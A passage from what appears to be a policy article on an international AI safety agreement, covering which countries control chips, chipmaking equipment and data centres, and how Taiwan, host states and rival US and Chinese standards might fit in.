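|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | Recognition as a participant, and security |
| Netherlands and Japan | Their companies make essential chipmaking equipment | Rules that bind competing suppliers equally |
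| South Korea | Its companies make most of the advanced memory in AI chips | The same, plus access to China's market |
| Gulf states, Malaysia and Singapore | They host large data centres for foreign companies | Reliable access to chips |
| India, Brazil and Indonesia | They have large grids and growing numbers of data centres | Funding and a share in writing the rules |

The countries that supply chipmaking equipment have already shown that a small group can coordinate. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced tools in 2023, after pressure from the United States. But they did so to slow China down, and under a safety agreement they would have to apply conditions to every buyer, including the United States.

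Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes its membership of organisations for sovereign states, so a treaty would probably have to leave out the place where most of the chips come from. A looser club might be able to include Taiwan, which already takes part alongside China in the FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Alternatively, a treaty could exempt non-members that meet its limits, as the Montreal Protocol does.

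Access to chips strongly influences countries that host data centres. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. If a company will replace its hardware to keep American suppliers, a host government will probably accept a disconnect switch and inspections for the same reason. In return, it would have good reason to insist that its own officials control the switch, because a shutdown ordered by Washington or Beijing on weak evidence could badly hurt a country that has built its economy around foreign data centres.

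Many of these governments would rather not choose a side. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If those partnerships and the American supply network each develop their own standards, a country might have an emergency contact in Beijing but not in Washington, or the reverse. Separate standards could still work if both networks send warnings in a common format. Singapore, which works with both powers and already takes part in joint testing of AI models, would be a natural place to try this.
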